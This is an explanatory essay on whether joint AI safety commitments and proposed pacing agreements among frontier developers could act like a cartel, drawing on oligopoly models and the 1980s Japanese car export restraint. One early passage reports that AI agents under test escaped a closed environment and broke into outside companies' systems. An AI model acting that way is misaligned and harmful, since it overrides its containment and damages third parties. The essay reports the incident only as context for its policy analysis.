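# Do collective voluntary AI safety commitments reduce competition among developers?

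## What AI developers have agreed to limit, and why competition is in question

Collective voluntary AI safety commitments are promises, not required by law, that competing AI developers make together about how they will test, release or train their systems. The first ones, from 2023, dealt mainly with testing and sharing information. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies have also talked about slowing down together, so that safety work can keep up with what the models can do.

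An agreement among AI developers to slow down together could reduce competition. Suppose four rival companies each plan to release a better model in March, then agree to wait until June. They may use the three months to find a dangerous flaw. Meanwhile, customers keep paying for the older models, and none of the four has to fear losing them to one of the others in April. The concern is whether those customers end up paying more or getting less for their money, and whether the four become harder for a newcomer to challenge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* takes the harshest view, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would produce a cartel (an agreement among competitors to restrict price, output, quality or innovation) and that established firms would profit from it. Chatbot subscribers have made a similar complaint in court.

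The companies have bound themselves to less than the headlines of autumn 2026 suggest, and whether the charge that they are reducing competition is fair depends first on what they have committed to do.

### From testing pledges to talk of a slowdown

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, with outside experts taking part, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Frontier models are those at or near the most capable level, and frontier developers are the companies that train them.

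Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company set its own level, and they did not agree on a common one.

Talk of a joint slowdown came two years later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents being tested had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.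 Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

In early August, several of the same companies agreed at a White House meeting to a voluntary framework that does affect release dates. Under it, a developer can give a new model to the government for up to 30 days before launch. The administration did not plan to publish the text. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and smaller labs worry that customers will move to "government-approved" closed models.

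Some politicians wanted the companies to go much further. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the frontier companies to work on it together.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law would otherwise be an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step matters most for competition. The law firm Holland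 & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such limits could cover the computing power used for training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

The heads of the other big labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Endorsing a direction requires little of a lab, though. The firm promise from the exchange was Altman's, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

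OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the body is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Meta did not join. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

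### The White House Accord

Four days after that report Zuckerberg signed a joint text all the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, bears the signatures of President Donald Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company is to set up:

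1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that hack into systems unprompted.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

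The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The Accord contains no penalties and is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Hindustan Times reported that those who attended the meeting without signing included Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

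Zuckerberg's signature is less of a reversal than it looks, because the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Meta had argued all along. Each company carries out the four layers on its own. Only the meetings are collective, and any joint limit depends on what the companies agree there. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

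On 30 November, Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the last two. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, rather than cap computing power. The essay gives no values for those thresholds. Amodei still opposes a pause, but now wants compulsory rules because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public.

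### Why the companies want to move together

A developer that holds back a model for safety loses sales and perhaps staff and investors, while everyone, including rivals that kept going, benefits from the lower chance of catastrophe. Economists call this a collective action problem: all developers would gain if they all held back, but none gains enough to do it alone. In the July statement, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, employees likewise wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

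Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its name for the problem from game theory, and a few invented numbers show how it works. Two developers each choose to race or to slow down. If both race, each gets an outcome worth 1. If both slow down, each gets 3, because the world is safer and neither has fallen behind. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the racer gets 4. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down. So both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down.

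A promise gets them to 3 only if each can check that the other is keeping it. This is the reason for insisting on verification, as Anthropic does in a conditional offer quoted in a Lawfare article. The company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The same four numbers also describe a cartel if "slow down" is replaced with "keep the price high". Each firm is tempted to undercut the other, both do, and both would earn more if they could trust each other not to. The numbers don't include the effect on customers. In a pure cartel, the firms' gain from 1 to 3 comes from customers paying higher prices, whereas in a pure safety agreement it comes from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits customers too. A real slowdown could involve some of each, and the companies' eagerness to join wouldn't show whether they expected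 to gain from higher prices or lower risk.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That goal is reasonable if the careful company would otherwise lose to the careless one. But a company can slow down without losing its advantage only if its rivals stop putting competitive pressure on it.

The claim that no company can slow down alone is also too broad. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic has put off the first large training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. So companies can delay briefly on their own, at least if they are in a strong position. The collective action argument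 is much more persuasive for a slowdown of a year or two, the span Amodei has in mind when he writes about what extra time could make possible.

Competition can also push towards safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and other companies then take an interest in it. If this effect is as strong as he believes, companies that all agree to a common standard may lose the incentive to exceed it.

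### Four kinds of joint measure

Joint measures differ widely in what they restrict. They can reduce output, which is how much of a product reaches customers; quality, which for an AI model includes both what it can do and how safely it does it; or speed, which is the rate at which quality improves.

| Kind of joint measure | Signed or agreed | Only proposed or endorsed | Direct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
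| Sharing safety information | 2023 pledges; Frontier Model Forum; regular meetings under the Accord | Wider exchange through a standards body | None |
| Common tests and audits | Testing before release (2023); an outside auditor for each company (the Accord) | Shared benchmarks from the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned | None, unless a failed test blocks a release |
| Delays to release | Government review of up to 30 days (August 2026) | Power for regulators to block a release | Output, and the quality on sale, while the delay lasts |
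| Caps on training or capability | Each company's own stopping point (Seoul, 2024) | Limits on computing power, on training runs or on AI that builds AI; the 60 to 90 day wait | Quality and speed |

A joint safety limit is a restriction on developing, training or releasing AI that competing developers adopt together for safety reasons. Jointly adopted delays and caps qualify. Sharing information does not, and common tests qualify only if models that fail must stay off the market. A pacing agreement is a joint safety limit that slows the rate at which frontier capabilities improve without halting development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created. The companies have not signed any joint text that sets a common cap of this kind.

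Before 2026, the discussion was mostly about the first two rows. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) gives joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as examples of useful coordination. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) sets the condition that such work should not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity". Companies can meet that condition by exchanging technical findings about a dangerous flaw while keeping their prices and business plans to themselves. A pacing agreement cannot meet it, because its purpose is to reduce the intensity of the race. Defenders of pacing therefore have to argue that the loss of competition is small or that the gain in safety justifies it.

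The rows also overlap. Nolan reported that the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the August framework's 30-day review. A company that uses its newest model to build the next one would then lose research time as well as sales, so a release delay would act partly like a cap on speed.

### Market power and the price of a given performance

Whether any of this hurts customers depends on market power. A firm or group of firms has market power if it can profitably keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. Four companies that delay their models together have little market power if customers can switch to a fifth company whose model is nearly as good. The fifth company is an outside rival, a competitor the agreement does not bind, such as a new entrant, a foreign developer or a publisher of open-weight models.

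The effect on competition also depends on whether the limit is binding in the economist's sense, meaning that it changes what firms do. A limit that isn't binding in this sense can neither raise prices nor improve safety. For example, a 30-day review does not bind a company that would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway. Much of the Accord may be non-binding in this sense as well as in the legal one, since AI developers already run their own evaluations.

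Economists have studied a similar arrangement to the joint safety limit in international trade. A voluntary export restraint (VER) is a limit on exports that an exporting country's government or firms accept, usually under pressure from the importing country. A well-known example is Japan's limit on car exports to the United States in the 1980s. As in an AI pacing agreement, competing firms hold back together with a government's support, and no law requires them to. The motives differ, since a VER protects producers in the importing country and a pacing agreement is meant to prevent disasters. But limiting supply affects prices regardless of the motive.

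With AI, the harm may be hard to see because list prices need not change. The useful measure is the quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a given level of performance. In an invented example, a customer pays $1,000 a month for a certain amount of work from a model. Without an agreement, a new model would do the same work for $500 a month from January, but the developers agree to wait until April. The customer's bill stays the same, yet over those three months the customer pays $1,500 more than they would have under competition. Economists call this gap an overcharge and usually state it as a percentage of the price without the restriction, here 100%. Calculating it requires knowing what the new model would have cost and when it would have come out, but an agreement that delays the model also removes the evidence for both.

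## How a joint limit can raise prices and profits

Firms that accept a joint limit can profit by selling less at a higher price, by spending less on outdoing one another, or by selling an old product for longer. Only the first resembles a textbook cartel, and it fits current AI commitments least well.

### Selling less at a higher price

Suppose the price customers will pay for a product is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units on sale. At a price of 60 they buy 40 units, and at a price of 10 they buy 90. Two firms make identical versions at a cost of 10 per unit, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If one firm charges 50, the other can take the whole market by charging 49. The first then cuts its price to 48, and so on until the price reaches 10. At that price, the firms sell 45 units each and make no profit.

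Now each firm agrees to sell no more than 25 units. Together they sell 50 units, which customers will buy at a price of 50 each. Undercutting no longer helps, because a firm that has sold its 25 units has nothing left to sell to the customers it attracts. Each firm earns 25 × (50 − 10) = 1,000. A monopolist in this market would charge 55 and earn 2,025, so the two firms together get nearly the whole monopoly profit without discussing prices. Customers lose 2,800, of which 2,000 goes to the firms and 800 is what customers would have gained from purchases that no longer happen.

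An outside rival with the same costs would lower the price, but not to the competitive level of 10. The capped firms still sell 50 units, so an outsider that sells q units gets a price of 50 − q and earns q × (40 − q). Its profit is highest at 20 units, which brings the price down to 30. The capped firms then earn 500 each and the outsider earns 400. Customers still pay three times the competitive price, because a lone outsider also profits from a high price and would earn less if it sold enough to bring the price down to 10. Two outsiders that undercut each other would return the price to 10.

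AI developers have not agreed to anything quite like the cap of 25 units. A limit on computing power would come close if it covered the chips that run models for customers as well as the chips that train them. A joint decision to offer a dangerous model only to a short list of approved customers would also come close. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Because it acted alone, its rivals are free to take the business. If all the leading developers paused general release together, the effect would be much like that of the cap.

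How much developers would gain from a joint limit depends on how customers respond to price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%. If that held for the whole market, a cap that cut usage by a tenth would raise prices by roughly 11% and leave revenue about the same. Profits would then rise by about what developers saved by serving less usage. The estimate is preliminary, and customers usually respond more strongly to prices when they have longer to adjust.

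### A cap at the level firms already sell

A cap can raise firms' profits even if it only forbids them to sell more than they sell now. Trade economists found this in the 1980s while trying to explain why exporters went along with voluntary export restraints, which seemed to cost them sales. Harris (1984) answered in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'* that a restraint can raise the profits of both the exporters and the domestic firms it protects. Krishna (1985) derived the same result in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*.

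Krishna's example has a domestic firm and a foreign firm that sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. Each firm's sales are 10 − 1.5 × its own price + its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Under free trade, each charges 5, sells 7.5 units and earns 37.5. Then the foreign firm accepts a cap of 7.5 units, the amount it already sells.

Before the cap, a domestic firm that raised its price would have lost customers to the foreign firm. Under the cap, the foreign firm cannot serve those customers, so its product becomes scarce and buyers bid up its price. The domestic firm therefore loses fewer sales when it raises its own price. In the model's solution with these numbers, the foreign firm raises its price from 5 to about 5.65, while the domestic firm switches unpredictably between about 5.22 and 7, charging the higher price roughly one time in five. The higher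 prices customers pay raise the domestic firm's profit from 37.5 to 40.8 and the foreign firm's to about 38.9.

The cap works here by preventing the foreign firm from selling more if the domestic firm raises its price. That threat had kept the domestic price at 5, although the foreign firm never had to act on it. The gain is larger when the two products are closer substitutes, because the threat then kept prices lower before the cap.

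The market with identical products behaves the same way. Suppose the two firms accept caps of 45 units each, which is what they sell when the price is 10. If one firm raises its price to 32.5, the other cannot take all of its customers because it is already selling as much as its cap allows. Assuming that the buyers who value the product most get the cheaper units, the first firm still sells 22.5 units and earns about 506 instead of nothing. The price of 10 therefore cannot last. It would be sure to stay at 10 only if each firm's cap were 90 units, enough for either firm to supply everyone.

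Later work narrowed the result. *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model* (Bjorksten 1994) lets firms choose their capacity before setting prices and finds that restraints hurt the exporting country, contrary to Harris and Krishna. *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary* (Karikari 1991) argues that the effect of restraints depends on how each firm reacts when its rival changes its behaviour, which in turn depends on the shape of demand and costs. AI developers choose their capacity when they build data centres, so Krishna's result may not apply to a cap on computing power.

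It seems more relevant to a cap on capability, though Krishna did not model one. Normally, a developer that raises its prices or lets its product stagnate risks a rival responding with a much better model. If all developers have promised not to train beyond a certain level, rivals can't respond this way without breaking their promise. The promise could therefore soften competition even if no developer had planned to pass that level this year.

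### Spending less on the race

Firms can also profit from a limit when prices do not move at all. Imagine four equal firms competing for a prize worth 100, say the profits from leading the next generation of models. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while its three rivals together spend S can expect to earn:

100 × x / (x + S) − x

Each firm increases its spending until one more unit would raise its expected prize by only one. This happens when 100 × S / (x + S)² = 1, where x is the firm's own spending and S is its rivals' total spending. The four firms are identical, so S = 3x and x = 18.75. Each has a one in four chance of winning the prize, worth 25, so its expected profit is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. Together, the firms spend 75 competing for a prize of 100.

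If all four firms halve their spending, their chances of winning stay the same. Each then spends 9.375 and expects a profit of about 15.6, two and a half times as much as before. A firm that halved its spending alone would reduce its chance of winning to one in seven and its expected profit to 4.9.

The lawsuit by chatbot subscribers depends on the same difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down. In the contest, slowing down reduces a firm's profit if it acts alone but increases it if all four firms slow down together.

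The agreement is fragile because if three firms keep to 9.375, the fourth does best by jumping to about 24.9, which earns it 22.1 and leaves each of the others with 8.3. Evaluators with an employee's access to each company could catch such a breach, and they would protect the firms' savings as well as they protect the public.

A joint wait could save AI developers large sums. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If a joint wait of 60 to 90 days delayed this growth by the same length of time, each developer's training costs at any given date would be 19 to 27% lower than otherwise. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. At that rate, the hardware for an identical training run costs 6 to 9% less after 60 to 90 days. The real savings would be smaller, because developers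 would still pay for data centres and researchers while they wait. There would be no savings if developers spent the money on safety research, which advocates of pacing say the extra time is for.

Whether an agreement to spend less harms customers depends on what the spending would have produced. In the contest, the prize is fixed, so everything spent on winning it is wasted from society's point of view, and an agreement to spend less harms nobody outside it. In AI, much of the same spending produces better models. Cutting duplicated work would be close to harmless, but customers would lose if developers cut research that would have made next year's model cheaper.

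Limits on training runs, computing power and AI that builds AI all fit this mechanism because they restrict what developers spend to get ahead. Shared tests and audits don't fit it because they add costs. Exchanging safety findings can save companies money by sparing them from repeating each other's experiments, but it doesn't change how they compete for customers.

### Keeping the old model on sale

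AI prices are unusual because customers expect them to fall sharply. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, and an agreement delays that fall by d days, customers pay k^(d/365) times what they would otherwise have paid. With k = 10, a 60-day delay leaves the price 46% above trend, and a 90-day delay leaves it 76% above.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of running a model that achieves a given score on standard tests fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Its main estimates cover models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on problems modelled on the AIME, a US mathematics competition.

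| Yearly fall in price | 30-day delay | 60-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (illustration) | 21% above trend | 46% | 76% |
| 5.3 times (science questions) | 15% | 32% | 51% |
| 11.7 times (mathematics problems) | 22% | 50% | 83% |

The table has a 30-day column because of the government review that companies accepted in August. Its figures are rough. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% confidence intervals for the yearly fall in price run from 2.4 to 11.5 times for the science questions and from 5.3 to 25.9 times for the mathematics, so the effect of a 90-day delay could be anywhere from 25% to more than 120%. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found yearly falls of between 9 and 900 times, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues think their rates are lower partly because they counted all the text a model generates to finish a test. Newer models often cost less per word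 but use many more words.

The table also overstates the loss to customers by assuming that prices would not fall at all until the agreement ended. Chips would keep getting cheaper, and engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models at lower cost. But much of the fall in price comes with new models. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of closed models almost never change a model's price once it is on sale. Customers save when a new model does the same work for less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and beat OpenAI's older GPT-4, which cost $30, on most tests.

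A third assumption is that customers feel the delay directly, as they would if companies held back finished models. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would instead wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, as Gupta explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Customers could buy the new model immediately, and any delay would reach them one generation later. That delay might be shorter than 60 days, because human researchers and older models would have kept working.

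A rule of this kind would apply to every generation, however, so the price gap would keep growing. If the rule stretched the time between generations from six months to eight, progress would run at three quarters of its former speed. If prices depend entirely on new generations and would otherwise have fallen by a factor of 5.3 each year, customers would pay about 52% more than they would have without the rule after one year, and about 130% more after two. A single delay would leave a constant percentage gap, which would close if the developers later caught up.

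Customers might never see their bills rise. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement on pacing, wrote that the signatories had in mind "a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, prices could fall faster under a pacing agreement than they do now and still be well above what they would have been under competition.

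Prices above the trend do not guarantee higher profits, either. Suppose the customer pays $1,000 a month for work that a delayed model would do for $500. If the old model costs $400 a month to run and the new one would cost $200, the developer makes $600 a month during the delay and would have made $300 without it. If the old model costs $800 to run and the new one would cost $100, the delay reduces the monthly profit from $400 to $200. In both cases the customer pays $500 a month more because of the delay. In the second case the developer also makes less, so it would want the agreement only for some other reason, such as safety or lower research spending.

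### Why firms may prefer a cap to a tax

A government that wanted less of some risky activity could tax it instead of capping it. In the market with identical products, a tax of 40 per unit would raise each firm's cost from 10 to 50. Competition would then hold the price at 50, and customers would buy 50 units, as they did under the cap. But the firms would make no profit, and the government would collect the 2,000 that they kept under the cap.

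The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this point about pollution in 1975. They asked why governments so often chose direct limits when most economists recommended taxes. In a comment on their article, *Polluters’ Profits and Political Response*, Yohe summarises their answer, which is that regulated firms prefer limits on quantity and can press politicians for them. A limit makes the industry restrict its output as a cartel would, and the extra profit lasts as long as newcomers cannot enter and produce beyond the limit. Main and Baird (1976), in a comment under the same title, found a mistake in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, but it concerned a separate two-person model.

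In 1971, George Stigler asked a similar question about limits on oil imports. He argued that if the aim was national defence, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the treasury would have collected the profits created by shutting out foreign oil. In Krishna's model, the foreign firm prefers a restraint to a tariff that cuts imports by the same amount, even if the government gives the firm the tariff revenue.

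None of the five principles in Amodei's November essay is a tax or a fee. A charge on very large training runs would also discourage them, but developers would have to pay it. There are respectable reasons besides profit to prefer a cap when a mistake could be disastrous. Yohe points to work by Martin Weitzman and others showing that the usual case for taxes weakens when regulators are uncertain about costs and benefits. If danger jumps once models pass some level of capability, a tax set slightly too low would lead to disaster, while a cap at least fixes how large training runs can be. The extra profit from a cap is a side effect, and a government could recover it by auctioning permits to train.

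### When a limit leaves prices alone

A limit has no effect on prices if it does not bind. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) estimates that Japan's restraint on car exports had almost no effect from 1981 to 1983 and larger effects later. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already keeps a new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, so a common 14-day rule would not change its practice, but a 60-day rule would. Harris and Krishna's work adds that, for a limit to have no effect on prices, firms that are below it today must also have enough room beneath it to respond if a rival raises its price.

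Prices also do not rise if enough outside rivals sell close substitutes. Open-weight models may not be close enough substitutes, despite their low prices. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of usage stayed below 30%. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi cites that usage figure to argue that customers care about much more than intelligence. If most customers will not switch for a 90% discount, they may not switch over a three-month delay either.

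The leading developers' power to raise prices also depends on how long a delay lasts. A delay at the frontier gives them little power to charge more for work that an outsider's model can already do, but customers have no alternative for work that only the newest models can do until outsiders catch up. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote that US frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An outsider therefore might not reach the frontier during a short delay, but probably would during a delay of a year.

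The leading developers' models may not be close substitutes for one another. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another company's models. This weakens the suspicion that developers want a delay to stop rivals from taking their customers. But Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many apps use several models at once, which should make it easier for them to move work to a cheaper one. Demirer and colleagues later found that most firms still concentrate their use on a single model.

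Finally, developers could keep competing over the models they already sell. A cap on training does not stop a developer from cutting the price of last year's model, and unless computing power is short, the developer can serve the customers it gains. Competition would then keep profit margins down during the slowdown, and customers would lose only the improvements that were delayed. One reason to doubt this is that developers tend to leave a model's price alone after launch. But they formed that habit while new models were arriving every few months. With nothing newer to sell, they might start cutting prices or compete harder on whatever else the agreement did not restrict.

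## What voluntary export restraints did to prices and rivals

In 1981, Japan capped the number of cars it would export to the United States. Japanese car makers then competed in ways the cap didn't limit, by putting more equipment into each car and later building factories in America. Economists' estimates of how much the cap added to the price of a Japanese car in 1984 range from roughly $400 to $2,400.

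### How Japan set and divided the limit

When petrol prices jumped in 1979, American buyers turned to small, economical cars, which Japanese firms made well. Japan exported 1.82 million cars to the United States in 1980, nearly three times as many as in the early 1970s (Atsumi, 2017, *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*). The car workers' union and Ford asked the US International Trade Commission for protection. The Commission refused because it judged that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had (Feenstra, 1984, *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*). Two senators then introduced a bill to limit Japanese imports to 1.6 million cars a year.

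The Reagan administration wanted to help the US car industry without appearing to restrict trade. Nelson's *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection* describes how the Japanese government repeatedly offered to limit exports if Washington would name a figure, which Washington refused to do. Japan's car makers worried that US authorities would prosecute them under antitrust law if they limited exports without a clear American commitment. In spring 1981 the US trade representative visited Tokyo, officially on other business, and Japan announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the first year, 7.7% below the previous level.

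Japan intended the limit to last three years, but it lasted thirteen. The ceiling rose to 1.85 million cars in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. President Reagan announced in March 1985 that the United States was no longer asking for the limit, but Japan kept it until 1994. Atsumi attributes this to fear of further trade disputes. Nelson points to the money the restraint was transferring to Japanese producers, about $2 billion by one estimate.

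Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave each car maker a fixed proportion of the export limit, based loosely on its existing market share. This reduced competition among the exporters, because a firm with a popular new model could not ship more of it at a rival's expense. In Atsumi's figures, for example, Honda sold about 138,000 more cars in the United States in 1984 than in 1981. Japanese-owned plants in the United States built about 139,000 cars in 1984, nearly all at Honda's factory in Ohio. Honda's sales of cars shipped from Japan therefore barely changed over those three years.

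Smaller exporters had to wait longer to get around their allocations by building cars in America. Mazda began in 1987, Mitsubishi in 1988, and Subaru and Isuzu at the end of 1989. Until then, each could sell more cars there only if MITI gave it a larger allocation. The limit also applied to Japanese cars that American companies sold under their own names. General Motors wanted more cars from Isuzu and Suzuki and lobbied for a higher limit, while Chrysler lobbied to keep the original one.

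### Higher prices and better cars

A cap on the number of cars gives exporters a reason to send better ones. Suppose scarcity lets sellers add $1,000 to the price of any Japanese car. A $5,000 car then costs 20% more and a $10,000 car only 10% more, so the expensive car looks like a better deal relative to the cheaper one than it did before. Exporters also have a reason to add equipment, because a car with air-conditioning counts the same toward the cap as a car without it.

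Feenstra tested this with prices and specifications for 22 Japanese models from 1980 to 1982. He used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature, such as weight, horsepower or air-conditioning, adds to a car's price. This method can then separate the part of a price rise due to better features from the rest.

The average price of a Japanese car rose 19.8% from 1980 to 1981. Prices of small American cars rose 11.4%, which Feenstra treated as general inflation, attributing the remaining 8.4 percentage points to the restraint. The quality of Japanese cars, as measured by their features, rose 5.3 points more than that of small American cars. Buyers got nothing in return for the other 3.1 points, a loss of about 3% of what Americans spent on Japanese cars that year, or roughly $330 million. Ignoring quality would have nearly tripled the estimated loss.

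Three expensive models, the Toyota Cressida, the Toyota Celica Supra and the Datsun 810 Maxima, became cheaper for what they offered even as their sticker prices rose. Buyers who wanted a basic car presumably lost the most, since makers had little reason to use their export allocations on one.

The 3% figure depends on the assumption that the restraint did not raise the prices of small American cars. If American firms charged more in response, as they do in Krishna's model of a capped rival, Feenstra subtracted part of the restraint's effect on prices along with inflation. Kim (1996), in *U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles*, found that American cars had large mark-ups in the early 1980s, even after adjusting for quality and economic conditions.

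Kim also found that the quality-adjusted price of Japanese cars fell steadily from 1981 to 1994, and concluded that the restraints caused American consumers no loss. That conclusion seems too strong, since a price can fall every year and still be higher than it would have been without the restraints.

### Two estimates of the damage

Feenstra's figures cover the first year, when demand for cars was weak. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, studied prices after demand recovered. He estimated how Japanese wages, interest rates, steel prices and the value of the yen had determined the price of Japanese cars before the restraint, then used the same relationship to predict later prices. The predicted price for 1984 was $6,110, about $2,400 below the actual average of $8,501.

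Crandall estimated that American cars cost $750 to $1,000 more in 1984 and 1985 because of the restraint on Japanese car exports. The restraint brought US car makers an extra $6 billion to $8 billion, between a third and 45% of their cash flow in those two years. He thought American prices would probably have risen far less if the domestic industry had been competitive. Because there were so few American firms, the limit on Japanese cars made it easier for them to hold back output too.

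However, most of the gap Crandall found comes from the price he predicted. Between 1982 and 1984, the actual price rose by $735, while the predicted price fell by about $1,300, mainly because the strong dollar lowered Japanese costs in dollar terms. If Japanese firms would have kept some of that saving instead of passing it on to buyers, his estimate of the overcharge is too high.

In the version of their study published in 1999, Berry and colleagues modelled the whole US car market from 1971 to 1990 rather than relying on a prediction from the years before the restraint. They used 2,217 observations, each of one car model in one year. Pages from the study reproduced in Rysman (2009), in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, show the method.

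They started with demand. In their model each buyer picks the car that offers the most value, or buys none, and buyers differ in how much they care about size, power, fuel costs and price. The researchers chose the strength of these preferences so that the model's market shares matched the real ones. This told them how many customers a firm would lose by raising a price, and so how large a mark-up would earn it the most profit. For a Japanese car, the price then breaks down as:

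price = production cost + mark-up + implicit tax

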